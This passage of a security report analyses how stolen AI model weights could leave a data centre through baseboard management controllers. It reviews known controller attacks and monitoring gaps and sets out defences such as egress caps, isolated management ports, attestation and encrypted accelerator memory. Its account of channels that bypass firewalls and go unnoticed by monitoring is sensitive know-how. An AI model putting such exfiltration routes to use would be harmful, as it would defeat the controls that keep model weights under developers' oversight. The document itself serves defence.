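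A firewall on the controller would help most before an attack, by limiting what an intruder could reach. An intruder who had taken full control of the controller could probably turn the firewall off or alter its logs, so a traffic count from the switch would be stronger evidence of what left the server.

### What is known about actual practice

The claim that nobody monitors management networks is plausible, but the public evidence for it is indirect. Government agencies, security testers and security companies have found related weaknesses. None appears to have counted how many operators record the traffic leaving their controllers.

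NSA and CISA make the broadest statement in their 2023 guidance, which Industrial Cyber quotes as saying that many organisations "fail to take the minimum action" to secure and maintain controllers. The agencies see a wide range of networks and have no product to sell, but they give no figures, and their statement is about basic upkeep. An organisation that never updates its controllers might still have a firewall that records everything they send.

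CISA's red teams, which attack organisations with their permission to test their defences, provide more detailed evidence about fewer organisations. CISA (2024) describes a test at a federal agency whose defenders did not detect the team during the first phase. The agency could establish the full extent of the intrusion only by combining logs from its hosts, internal network, outgoing traffic and login systems. So it had records of outgoing traffic, but nobody had detected the intruders from them at the time.

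CISA's *Enhancing Cyber Resilience* describes a red team assessment of a critical infrastructure organisation and concludes that the organisation relied too heavily on endpoint detection software and had too little protection on the network. A defender with the same priorities would struggle to notice a compromised controller, because endpoint software runs on the host, not on the controller.

Even when security tools raise alerts, an effective response isn't guaranteed. eWeek's *CISA Red Team Tests Expose Cloud and Identity Gaps in Critical Infrastructure* describes two further organisations. At one, defenders did not respond effectively to alerts, partly because there were too many and security staff worked separately from the people who ran the systems. At the other, staff isolated three compromised workstations within 2 to 20 minutes of the alerts.

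CISA observed these failures directly, so its tests are strong evidence about the organisations involved, but they are weak evidence about AI companies' management networks. The published findings concern ordinary workstations, servers and networks, and they come from too few organisations to show how common such failures are. The second organisation in eWeek's account also shows that practice varies widely.

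Security companies, which have a commercial interest in the problem, supply most of the figures about controllers. Moore co-founded runZero, which sells software for finding devices on a network. The company advises customers to isolate controllers and add "enhanced monitoring" to any remaining management connections. *Out of band, out of mind* (Kerner, 2026) reports that Moore's team confirmed 123 vulnerabilities in management controllers and related devices from eight vendors. Some of the devices were attached to a million dollars' worth of GPU hardware and had a web login with no password.

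A commercial interest doesn't make these findings wrong. Other researchers can repeat a scan, and manufacturers can check a reported flaw. But the findings measure how easily someone could break into a controller, not whether anyone would notice what happened afterwards.

The exposed controllers hint at weak monitoring, since an organisation that has not noticed its controller is reachable from the internet is probably not studying that controller's traffic either. But according to Kerner, many exposures begin by accident, when a controller on a shared port loses its settings and automatically takes an address on whatever network it finds. Such a controller is outside the management network, so even careful monitoring there would miss it. These accidents therefore don't show how well operators monitor the controllers that remain on the management network.

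An operator can answer this question for its own site more directly than any of these studies could. It can send a large, harmless file from one controller to an approved machine outside the management network and see whether, and how quickly, anyone notices. A reviewer could also ask how much data each controller sent out last month. If nobody can produce those figures, the operator is not monitoring volume, even if its policy requires it.

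### What Anthropic has disclosed

Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) reports that the company had introduced "preliminary egress bandwidth controls", which limit how fast data can leave the environments that hold model weights. Unusual bandwidth use can alert the company to a possible theft, and its security systems can then block the traffic.

Anthropic described this measure as more experimental than the others it had adopted. It expected the limits eventually to be low enough to make it very difficult to copy the weights out before anyone noticed, which implies that they were not yet that low in May 2025. One early benefit was that setting limits forced the company to find out how data was leaving its systems. This could have uncovered a forgotten route through a management network, if the company checked those networks too.

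The document doesn't mention management networks or baseboard management controllers, but it does list intrusion detection for continuous network monitoring, central logs with automated analysis, and automatic alerts for suspicious activity. Any of these could cover controllers. Whether the bandwidth limits cover them depends on where Anthropic enforces those limits. A limit at the edge of the whole site would apply to the management network's traffic, but a limit at the production network's exit would not if the management network had its own link to the outside, as in NVIDIA's Rubin design.

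The omission is not evidence of a gap, because Anthropic says it added more than 100 security controls and describes only some of them, most at a high level. A company also has good reason not to publish what it monitors. The controls may have changed considerably since then, and one company's account doesn't show what other developers do.

In a rented data centre, the developer might not run the management network. Anthropic requires outside partners that deploy its models to have equivalent security. Its examples include audit logging, logical separation and penetration testing but not bandwidth limits, though the list may be incomplete. The cloud provider may also own the records of what the controllers send, in which case the developer would need an agreement to see them.

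## Have attackers used management controllers to move data?

Attackers have taken over baseboard management controllers, and one group has used a related technology in business PCs to transfer files while bypassing the host's firewall. None of the incidents below is known to have involved stealing large amounts of data through a server's controller, and Moore's timeline of attacks on controllers from 2013 to 2025 lists no such theft. This may be because thieves have easier routes or because defenders don't notice these thefts.

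| Case | What the attackers used | What they did | Data theft |
|---|---|---|---|
| PLATINUM, reported in 2017 | A remote management feature in business PCs | Transferred files past the host's firewall | None reported |
| JungleSec, 2018 | Poorly secured server controllers | Broke in and encrypted files for ransom | None reported |
| iLOBleed, reported in 2021 | An implant in HPE controllers | Wiped disks repeatedly | None reported |
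| CVE-2024-54085, listed in 2025 | A flaw in AMI's controller firmware | Not public | Not public |

### PLATINUM's hidden file transfers

PLATINUM is a hacking group, probably state-sponsored, that has attacked organisations in South and Southeast Asia. In June 2017 Microsoft reported a new version of the group's file-transfer tool. The old version sent files through the operating system's normal network functions, where a firewall on the PC could block them. The new one used Intel's Active Management Technology (AMT), which lets a company's IT staff manage PCs remotely. AMT's serial-over-LAN feature gives the PC a virtual serial port and carries the port's data over the network.

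AMT works much like a server's controller on a shared port. It runs on its own small processor, with its own operating system and network software, and reaches the PC's network hardware without going through the host's operating system. It keeps working when networking is disabled on the host.

But AMT is part of the chipset in business PCs, while a server's controller is a separate chip. AMT is also off by default.

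PLATINUM could use AMT without exploiting a flaw in it. Switching AMT on takes administrator rights, and opening a session takes a username and password. Microsoft could not tell whether the group had switched AMT on or had found it already in use. Either way, PLATINUM had to break into the PCs first, and then used AMT to hide its later activity.

Microsoft had seen the tool on only a handful of computers and knew of no earlier malware that misused a chipset in this way. It did not report which files the group had moved. In Microsoft's demonstration, the tool copies malware onto a PC. Theft would require moving data off the machine, which the channel also allows. The case therefore proves that attackers have used a management feature for hidden transfers, but not that they stole anything through it.

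Microsoft also said that its security software, running on the PC, could detect this misuse of AMT. The firewall could not block the traffic, but the group's tool was a program on the PC, so the software could recognise its behaviour. If a server's controller read data directly from the host, there might be no such program to detect.

Microsoft gave no speed for the channel. Serial connections are meant for text, and a PC's serial port traditionally has a top speed of 115,200 bits per second. Sending 1 TB at that rate would take more than two years. A virtual port can be faster, so this is only a rough guide, but this kind of channel suits documents and small programs much better than model weights. A server's controller uses an ordinary network connection, which is nearly 900 times as fast even at a shared port's limit of 100 Mbps.

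### JungleSec and iLOBleed

Paganini (2018), in *Hackers infect Linux servers with JungleSec Ransomware via IPMI Remote console*, reported that JungleSec ransomware had been infecting servers through their controllers' unsecured IPMI interfaces since early November. The attackers encrypted victims' data and demanded 0.3 bitcoin (about $1,100 at the time), according to Hall (2019), in *Linux Servers Appear Most Affected by IPMI Enabled JungleSec Ransomware Attacks*.

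The JungleSec attackers used the controller to get into the host, then encrypted its files in place. This didn't require sending the files anywhere, so the attacks are not evidence that a controller can carry data out unnoticed. They do show that ordinary criminals demanding small ransoms could get from a controller to the files on its host.

Eclypsium's *The iLOBleed Implant* reports that 44 of 7,799 HPE controllers exposed to the internet showed obvious signs of ransomware on their login screens.

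The Record's *Threat actor uses HP iLO rootkit to wipe servers* reports that the Iranian security company Amnpardaz found the iLOBleed implant while investigating several incidents from 2020 onwards. The attackers had disguised it as part of the firmware in HPE's iLO management controllers. It wiped the server's disks at intervals, so reinstalling the operating system did not end the attack.

The implant also faked firmware updates by blocking the installation and displaying the new version number. But Amnpardaz noticed that infected controllers still showed the old login page, which HPE had redesigned in the newer firmware.

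HPE and Amnpardaz disagreed about how well updates protected customers. In *More information on iLOBleed Rootkit* (2022), a thread on HPE's customer forum, a customer posted a reply from HPE support saying the company had fixed the underlying flaw in 2017. A poster who claimed to work for Amnpardaz answered that the attacks had also affected fully patched servers, partly because many of them could be downgraded to older, vulnerable firmware. Nobody in the thread confirmed the poster's identity. Both statements can be true, because a patch can fix a flaw without removing an implant that is already there.

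Researchers have not identified the attackers. Amnpardaz thought the cost of the operation pointed to an advanced group. Critical Insight's *The ILOBleed Vulnerability and IPMI Network Security* notes that Amnpardaz had seen the implant only in Iran.

iLOBleed proves that attackers can keep control of a server's controller through a reinstallation and use it to damage the host's disks. That meets the first of the four conditions for stealing weights by this route, a compromised controller, and part of the second, access to the data. But erasing a disk is easier than copying a model from it. The attacker doesn't have to find the right files, decrypt them or send them anywhere.

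Eclypsium writes that the attackers "could just as easily steal data", but it gives no example and doesn't address whether terabytes could leave the network unnoticed.

### A flaw under attack, and many more found since

In June 2025 CISA (2025) added CVE-2024-54085 to its catalogue of vulnerabilities that attackers are known to have used. The flaw lets an attacker bypass the login on controllers that run AMI's MegaRAC firmware. Eclypsium discovered the flaw and disclosed it that March. According to its *A Historic First*, this was the first controller vulnerability in the catalogue.

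CISA cited "evidence of active exploitation", which is stronger than a researcher's warning that a flaw could be used. But neither CISA's announcement nor Eclypsium's article names an attacker, a victim or a purpose. A record in the vulnerability database GCVE lists use by ransomware groups as "Unknown". It also gives 80% confidence that attackers had successfully used the flaw, but its source is CISA's catalogue, so it adds no independent evidence.

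Eclypsium, which sells products that protect firmware, suggests that attackers could use management controllers to steal training data from AI data centres. It describes no case of this.

Researchers have since found many more flaws. runZero's *Lights Out BMC Research*, published in August 2026, lists eight affected product families: OpenBMC, AMI MegaRAC, Dell iDRAC, HPE iLO, Supermicro, Fujitsu, H3C and Raritan. The company says an attacker could use the flaws to take over or disrupt controllers, and perhaps to get around the separation between networks. It is withholding technical details until manufacturers have had time to respond. In September, runZero disclosed critical flaws in how OpenBMC implements IPMI. Some let attackers bypass the login, and others let them gain higher privileges.

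These are laboratory findings, not reports of attacks. Moore's team examined 282 firmware versions from 40 vendors, drafted 35 advisories to manufacturers, and confirmed some of the flaws on physical servers. The researchers relied heavily on AI language models, which processed 38 billion tokens for the project in one month. Attackers can use similar models, so a lack of usable flaws probably isn't what protects controllers.

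### Bloomberg's unproven allegation

The best-known story about data theft through controllers may not be true. In October 2018 *Bloomberg Businessweek* reported that Chinese agents had arranged for factories to add tiny chips to motherboards made for Supermicro. *The China SuperMicro Hack* (Weaver, 2018) summarised the allegation that the chips corrupted the controllers, which then contacted a server under Chinese control and waited for instructions. Bloomberg said almost 30 companies were affected, including Apple and Amazon.

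Apple, Amazon and Supermicro all denied the story. A statement from Supermicro (2021) quotes the US Secretary of Homeland Security and the Director of National Intelligence, who both said in 2018 that they had seen no evidence for it. The National Security Agency said it was "befuddled".

Supermicro also hired an outside company to inspect its motherboards. Fortune (2018) reported that the inspectors found "absolutely no evidence of malicious hardware". This evidence is weaker than it sounds because Supermicro paid for the inspection and did not publish the full report.

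Bloomberg returned to the subject in February 2021 with a longer account of alleged US investigations into Supermicro. Hackett (2021), in *Bloomberg’s ‘big hack’ sequel only raises more questions*, criticised the account's heavy use of anonymous and second-hand sources. He noted that Bloomberg had never retracted the original story, but that none of the alleged chips had appeared in public.

Weaver, a computer security researcher, considered the attack plausible and expected independent confirmation within weeks, because many companies would now test their servers and finding a single corrupted one would be enough. In Schneier on Security's *That Bloomberg Supply-Chain-Hack Story* (2018), the cryptographer Bruce Schneier agreed that the attack was plausible but did not believe it had happened. He argued that a photograph of one of the chips would have surfaced if someone had planted them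 on a large scale.

The story therefore can't serve as a precedent. Even if it were true, the traffic Weaver describes is a small request for instructions, which a controller could make without being able to send terabytes unnoticed.

### Why there may be no public case of bulk theft

The absence of a known case is informative only if somebody would probably have found and published one. That condition holds fairly well for the chips Bloomberg described, because many companies had a reason to look for them and the chips would have stayed on the motherboards. A transfer through a controller is harder to find afterwards, because it may leave little to examine if nobody recorded the traffic at the time.

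If each theft through a controller had a one in ten chance of becoming public (an invented figure), the chance that all of them stayed secret would be about 35% for ten thefts and about 4% for thirty. A lack of public reports is therefore decent evidence that the practice isn't common, but it does little to rule out a few operations by a careful group.

An intruder who controls a server can usually send data through the server's own network connection, which is much faster than the controller's. At a site that doesn't monitor that connection well, using the controller takes more work and moves data more slowly. Schneier made a similar argument about the alleged chips, saying attackers had easier and less obvious ways to put backdoors into networking equipment.

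Attackers seem to prefer other targets to management controllers. Eclypsium cites a 2025 Verizon report that found an eightfold rise in attacks exploiting flaws in network edge devices. Eclypsium also says that more than half of the flaws on CISA's 2024 list of the most routinely exploited vulnerabilities affected network infrastructure. But it sees controllers as part of the same trend and expects attackers to target them more.

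If easier routes explain the absence, it is weak evidence that a company with strong defences is safe. When a developer tightly limits what its hosts can send, those routes become harder to use and the controller becomes more attractive to attackers. PLATINUM's behaviour fits this pattern, since it used AMT to evade security tools on networks where it already had access.

The known cases also suggest that defenders could miss a compromised controller for a long time. The Record reports that very few security products can detect malware at iLO's level, and Critical Insight says that HPE does not let customers read the firmware directly. Another cause, according to InfoQ's *BMC Vulnerabilities Put Thousands of Servers at Risk of Hardware-Level Compromise*, is that companies often leave controllers to their hardware teams, outside the main security programme.

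Destructive attacks are also easier to notice than those that only copy files. Amnpardaz called the wiping a "blatant mistake" because it made the iLOBleed implant more likely to be found. Axios' *Notorious Platinum hacker group resurfaces* (2019) reports that the PLATINUM malware Microsoft first described in 2016 had gone undetected for at least seven years.

A terabyte transfer is harder to hide than an implant, because it adds to the byte count of every switch it crosses, while an implant can go without sending any traffic. Poor detection can therefore explain the absence of known thefts only at sites where nobody checked those counts, and there is little evidence on how many sites check them.

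Some victims may also have detected a theft and kept it secret. CISA, for example, announced that it had evidence of attackers using the AMI flaw but gave no details. An AI company that lost its weights would have commercial and security reasons to say as little as possible.

Ordinary criminals probably don't often steal data through controllers, mainly because they have easier routes. Extortionists have to contact their victims to get paid, so if they regularly used controllers to steal data, some cases would probably have become public, as the JungleSec attacks did. Intelligence agencies don't need to contact their victims, and a state that stole a model could run it in secret. The public record is therefore little help in judging whether the attackers in RAND's top two levels have used this route.

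## What closes or narrows this route?

An operator can close this route by giving the management network no connection out of the site. If some traffic has to leave, limiting all outbound traffic to a total of about 0.25 Mbps would mean a thief needed a year to send one terabyte of weights. The limit works even if nobody notices the theft, but only if it covers every exit. Keeping the weights in memory that a baseboard management controller can't read would be better still, but current AI chips only partly support this.

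### Dedicated ports with sharing turned off

The first step is to give each controller a dedicated network port and disable its access to the host's. Dell Technologies recommends an isolated management network that operators never expose to the internet.

Each server needs one cable and one switch port for a dedicated management connection, so a thousand servers need 21 extra 48-port switches. Turning off port sharing also turns off automatic failover, so if a management switch breaks, administrators can't reach the controllers behind it until someone replaces the switch. Keeping a spare on site shortens that delay.

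The main weakness of turning off sharing is that an intruder who has taken over the management controller may be able to turn it back on. Operators can catch this by regularly auditing the address lists on the production switches. For new servers, a firmer fix is to order boards without an NC-SI connection, so that sharing cannot be turned on.

Dedicated ports put the controllers' traffic on one network, where the operator can control it with a short set of rules. The ports don't keep data inside the site by themselves.

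### Refusing outbound traffic by default

A firewall can block all outbound traffic from the management network except to permitted destinations, which might be one log collector and one time server. It also has to refuse connections from outside, because a controller's replies can carry data.

Anthropic now blocks outbound traffic from its computing clusters by default, according to eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic Tightens Claude Security After Agents Access Live Systems*. This rule stops a compromised controller from sending data out only if it also covers the clusters' management links.

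Local servers can handle updates and alerts, and work best as separate machines. The update server needs to receive large files but send very little, while the alert server sends only short messages. If one machine did both jobs, an intruder who took it over would have a fast connection in both directions. The alert server can also write its own message, such as "fan failed, server 212", and discard whatever else the controller sent.

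The operator should also isolate the controllers from one another. Many switches have a setting that lets each port exchange packets with the management servers but not with other ports. A compromised controller then can't attack its neighbours directly or pass data to them. Controllers rarely need to communicate with each other, so this disrupts little, though some vendors' group-management features would stop working. Isolating the controllers doesn't protect against an intruder on the head node, which can still reach all of them.

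The biggest drawback of closing the exit is that a manufacturer's engineers can no longer log in remotely to provide support. Staff have to export diagnostic files themselves or wait for a visit, which is slow to arrange at a very secure site. The draft SL5 standard by Thiergart and colleagues requires a fully cleared employee to escort any visitor who lacks the highest clearance, and two authorised people to be present at all times.

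A large cluster can absorb some of this delay by moving work to spare servers while the broken one waits for repair. In an emergency, the operator can open the firewall temporarily. Anthropic already requires a second person to approve each employee's request for access to weights, and the permission expires automatically. Firewall exceptions granted on the same terms would be less likely to stay open after the repair.

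### The reasoning behind egress caps

A firewall protects the weights only if its rules are right. An egress cap is meant to limit how much a thief can take if those rules are wrong and nobody detects the theft. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues, 2026) argues that if only 10 GB leaves a data centre, a thief can't have stolen more than 10 GB, whatever method they used.

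A cap on uploads is practical when the weights are much larger than the data that legitimately has to leave. Rinberg and colleagues credit the idea to RAND's 2024 report, Greenblatt's Redwood Research post *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits*, and Anthropic's 2025 account of its security. Greenblatt wrote in the post that the general proposal was probably already well known.

Greenblatt estimated how much data a company's best model would need to send out over its lifetime. He imagined a future model with 100 TB of weights that wrote a short book of 100,000 tokens for each of the world's 8 billion people, or 800 trillion tokens in total. If the company could compress each token to 0.1 bits, the books would take up 10 TB, a tenth of the size of the weights.

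The compression would use a weaker model that the company could accept losing. One copy would run alongside the protected model and another outside the boundary. Both would predict the next token, so the protected side would need to send only enough information to correct the predictions.

Both of Greenblatt's main assumptions look optimistic. In the experiments he reported, small models compressed text to less than 1 bit per token, but he thought 0.1 bits was unlikely without further measures. At 1 bit per token, the books would take up 100 TB, the same size he assumed for the weights. If frontier models are closer to 10 TB, as the earlier estimates suggest, the books would be ten times the size of the weights.

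Greenblatt himself gave the idea about a 25% chance of cheaply preventing any theft that doesn't involve a physical break-in, and about a 60% chance of being a useful line of defence.

Rinberg and colleagues have since tested stronger compression. Their best lossless method reduced chatbot conversations to about 9% of their original size, half the size the same compression model achieved without specialised training. They also tested a method that sends only ten bits per answer. A small model outside the boundary drafts an answer and generates ten yes-or-no questions about it, and the large model returns one bit for each.

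The small model then solved some of the problems that it had failed and a larger model could solve: 23% to 72% on easier benchmarks and 7% to 38% on harder ones. The method is therefore a long way from replacing ordinary answers. Much of the gain also came from the small model checking its own work. On a set of school mathematics problems, it solved 23% of these with the large model's help and 19% when it answered its own questions.

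These difficulties concern production traffic, which carries text, images and video to waiting customers, whereas a management network has no such customers. If each of 1,000 controllers sent a 500-byte status message out of the site every minute, the total would be about 0.07 Mbps, and the operator could cut it further by reporting only faults. The case for a cap is therefore stronger on the management network than on the production links for which researchers proposed it.

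### Calculating the cap

The highest safe rate is the size of the weights in bits divided by the time the defender wants a theft to take. For one terabyte of weights and a theft that takes a year, that is 8 trillion bits divided by about 31.5 million seconds, which gives a cap of about 0.25 Mbps, or 2.7 GB a day.

| Size of the stolen copy | Cap for a 30-day theft | Cap for a one-year theft |
|---|---|---|
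| 0.25 TB | 0.77 Mbps | 0.06 Mbps |
| 1 TB | 3.1 Mbps | 0.25 Mbps |
| 10 TB | 31 Mbps | 2.5 Mbps |

A defender should set the bandwidth cap based on the smallest useful copy of the weights, which may be much smaller than the files on the company's disks. If a thief could shrink 1 TB of weights to a quarter of that size, copying them out under a 0.25 Mbps cap would take only three months. At the 16-fold compression that Brown and colleagues consider realistic, it would take 23 days. They also tried training a model to resist compression, but this made it only 3% to 10% harder to compress.

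The cap also has to apply to the combined traffic from all the sites that hold the same weights. Four sites capped at 0.25 Mbps each could together leak 1 TB in about three months.

A cap this low slows repairs. A 2 GB diagnostic file would take about 18 hours to leave the site. A graphical remote console would be unusable from outside, although a text console at the traditional 115,200 bits per second would fit within the cap. Administrators could avoid most of these delays by working inside the boundary, where the cap doesn't apply.

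### Why the management uplink has to count

A bandwidth cap limits theft only if it covers every link that leaves the boundary. Suppose a company caps its production links at 0.25 Mbps but leaves a 1 Gbps management uplink uncapped. A thief would need about a year to send 1 TB over the production links, but only a little over two hours over the management uplink.

A cap on the production links also limits any controller on a shared port. An operator who follows the earlier advice and moves the controller to a dedicated port removes that limit, unless the management network has its own cap.

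Greenblatt's design avoids the problem by routing every cable through a single entrance to the building, where the operator can measure all the traffic together. An existing data centre may have many entrances. Its operator would have to list every outgoing link, including those for building systems and disaster recovery, and divide the total allowance among them.

### Anthropic's limits and the SL5 draft

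Anthropic introduced its preliminary egress limits in May 2025 as part of a security standard that does not cover state-backed programmes aimed specifically at the company. The limits are therefore not evidence of protection against attackers in RAND's top two levels. Anthropic described them as a step towards keeping weights on air-gapped networks, which it said it might eventually need to do.

It is hard to tell from public documents how tight the limits are now. Anthropic left some details out of its *Frontier Safety Roadmap*, partly to avoid telling attackers too much about its current protections.

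The draft SL5 standard (version 0.1, March 2026) puts AI development on an air-gapped network and isolates the systems that can access protected weights in "weight enclaves" within that network. Its control SC-7(10) limits how fast data can leave each enclave.

The control number comes from a catalogue of security controls published by the US standards agency NIST. NIST tells organisations to prevent exfiltration and test their defences. It suggests methods such as monitoring for unusual traffic, but not a fixed limit on volume. Thiergart and colleagues add a limit enforced by hardware, which should hold "even if attempts go undetected". They leave open how many megabits per second to allow, which should be set according to the model's size and the expected attackers.

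The limit has major drawbacks. Each enclave has to fit in one facility, and no network may connect two enclaves directly. Staff have to carry larger transfers on encrypted physical media. The draft acknowledges that these restrictions could make it infeasible to train one model across several sites. To save capacity, it suggests processing results inside the enclave and sending out only what people need, for example by removing a model's intermediate reasoning from its answers.

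The draft doesn't mention management ports, baseboard management controllers or out-of-band networks. It does appear to cover them, because SC-7(10) applies to outbound flows from the enclave, including those over a management cable that leaves it. But an engineer who thought only of the links that carry models and answers could miss that cable and believe the enclave complied. A later version could prevent this by naming management links and requiring a test transfer from a controller.

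The draft also lists the isolation of shared power, cooling and fire suppression between protected sites as an open question. This matters for the management network too, because NVIDIA's GB200 design connects the cluster to the building management system.

### When the switch itself is compromised

Most operators would enforce a cap with a switch or firewall, but an attacker might control the software on those devices too. A compromised switch could ignore its limit and report false totals.

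Greenblatt recommends outgoing cables that can physically carry data only at a limited rate, so that a theft takes a long time even if all the monitoring fails. Ordinary network cables are too fast for this. Even early Ethernet's 10 Mbps is 40 times the rate at which 1 TB would take a year to send. A traditional serial line would be slow enough, taking more than two years to send a terabyte.

Another answer is to use several simple devices from different makers. If two rate limiters sit in series on the same cable, the cap holds as long as either of them works. The SL5 draft applies this principle to encryption between sites, requiring two devices in series from different suppliers. Greenblatt suggests applying the principle to measurement too, with optical splitters that give each meter its own copy of the outgoing signal. He also suggests building some of the meters with unusual manufacturing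 processes, in case ordinary hardware contains a backdoor.

This equipment costs money and adds parts that can fail. If a limiter cuts the link when it breaks, the site loses its outside management connection until someone repairs it. But a device that only counts or delays packets can be much simpler than a switch and easier to inspect.

A cap doesn't stop an intruder from using the model where it is. Greenblatt notes that someone who controlled the data centre could run the model there without supervision and send out only its answers, which are far smaller than the weights.

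### Keeping the weights from the controller

The remaining defences are meant to leave a compromised controller with nothing useful to send. A controller might find weights on the server's disks, in the host's memory or in the accelerators' memory. Encryption protects the disks as long as the keys are stored elsewhere. Many servers also have an input-output memory management unit, which restricts the parts of the host's memory that each connected device can read. Turning it on has few drawbacks, but a controller that can change the host's firmware settings might be able to turn it off.

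The SL5 draft puts the protection in the accelerator. The weights arrive encrypted, and the chip decrypts them only inside its own protected memory. It encrypts them again before sending them anywhere the host can read. A controller that copied the host's memory or disks would get encrypted data, which is useless without the keys.

Current chips don't fully meet this requirement. According to Thiergart and colleagues, memory isolation in NVIDIA's Blackwell accelerators depends on a trusted execution environment, a protected area in the host's main processor. The draft calls for the accelerator to enforce the isolation itself. This dependence on the host matters because a controller can restart the host and install firmware on it. Processor makers design these protected areas to withstand compromised system software, so a controller couldn't necessarily read the weights. But an attacker who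 defeated the processor's protection would also weaken the accelerator's.

The draft identifies two further gaps. The security claims for commercial accelerators exclude physical attacks. Current designs also don't prevent a compromised host from combining permitted operations to extract the weights. One possible remedy is Ascend-CC, a 2024 research design that treats the main processor as untrusted and checks the order of operations. Another is to let the accelerator run only larger blocks of code that the developer has checked as a whole, but this makes the software more complicated to build.

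The main obstacle is time, because chip makers need years to add such features and customers have to ask for them before the design is final. The draft's target for SL5 is 2028 or 2029, so companies that use today's accelerators will have to rely mainly on network defences.

### Simpler and attested controllers

Manufacturers can also replace the controller. Oxide, a US company that sells complete racks of servers, uses a small service processor instead of a conventional baseboard management controller. The processor runs Hubris, a compact open-source operating system that Oxide wrote for it, and a separate chip checks the processor's firmware. Less software leaves fewer places for flaws, and outsiders can inspect the code.

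A simpler controller could still send data if an intruder took it over. The benefit depends partly on how fast the controller connects to the host. At 1 Mbps, about the speed of the simple links used for sensors, it would take three months to fetch 1 TB. A controller with a PCIe connection could do it in under an hour.

Replacing controllers is expensive for an operator with thousands of servers, because the controller is part of the motherboard. Administrators may also lose familiar tools, such as a graphical console. Oxide designed its first racks for general-purpose computing, so an AI company couldn't replace its accelerator servers with them, but it could ask its suppliers for the same features.

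Attestation may be easier to introduce. When a device with this feature starts, it records a fingerprint of its firmware and signs the fingerprint with a key built into the hardware. Another machine compares the fingerprint with that of the approved version before trusting the device. Firmware containing an implant like iLOBleed should fail that comparison.

Attestation shows which firmware started, but not whether that firmware has flaws. An intruder who exploited a flaw in approved firmware while it was running might still pass attestation. Restarting the controller would remove the intruder if they had changed nothing permanent, but they could return until the manufacturer fixed the flaw.

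The SL5 draft requires attestation for accelerators but not specifically for controllers. For other components, it defers to existing frameworks, including a US government standard that requires startup checks on all components that support them. A controller without that support could therefore go unchecked.

### Sites run by someone else

All the network defences are harder for a developer to apply when a cloud provider runs the data centre. The developer may not be able to see the firewall rules or install a rate limiter, and the provider needs its management network to maintain equipment for many customers.

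The number of such sites may grow. In December, Wheatley (2026) reported on a plan to offer frontier models at customers' premises, in *AWS and Anthropic bring frontier AI to customers' on-premises environments*. If the weights are on hardware there, the security of the management network may depend on organisations with much less experience of protecting weights.

A developer's contract could require the provider to cap the management uplink, report how much data leaves through it and allow test transfers. According to eSecurity Planet, Anthropic already requires outside organisations that evaluate its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to use test environments without internet access by default, and to check the isolation before every evaluation. Those rules are meant to contain the models' behaviour, not to protect weights, but they show that a developer can demand regular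 checks as well as written promises.

A provider may refuse to rebuild a shared management network for one customer. The developer could then ask for a separate group of servers with its own management switches, which would cost more and leave less spare capacity to share. The developer could also keep its most capable models at sites it controls.

A watermark could help trace a theft from an outside site, though it would not prevent one. Brown and colleagues embedded a 128-bit code in one layer of a model's weights and could still read it after further training. Adding the code took a tenth of a second on one accelerator. If each site received a differently marked copy, the developer could tell which site a stolen copy came from. The researchers did not test whether a thief could deliberately remove the mark.

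Protected accelerator memory would help most at these sites, because it depends much less on how well the provider runs its network. The developer could withhold the decryption key until it had verified the accelerator's identity and firmware, and the provider's controllers would handle only encrypted weights.
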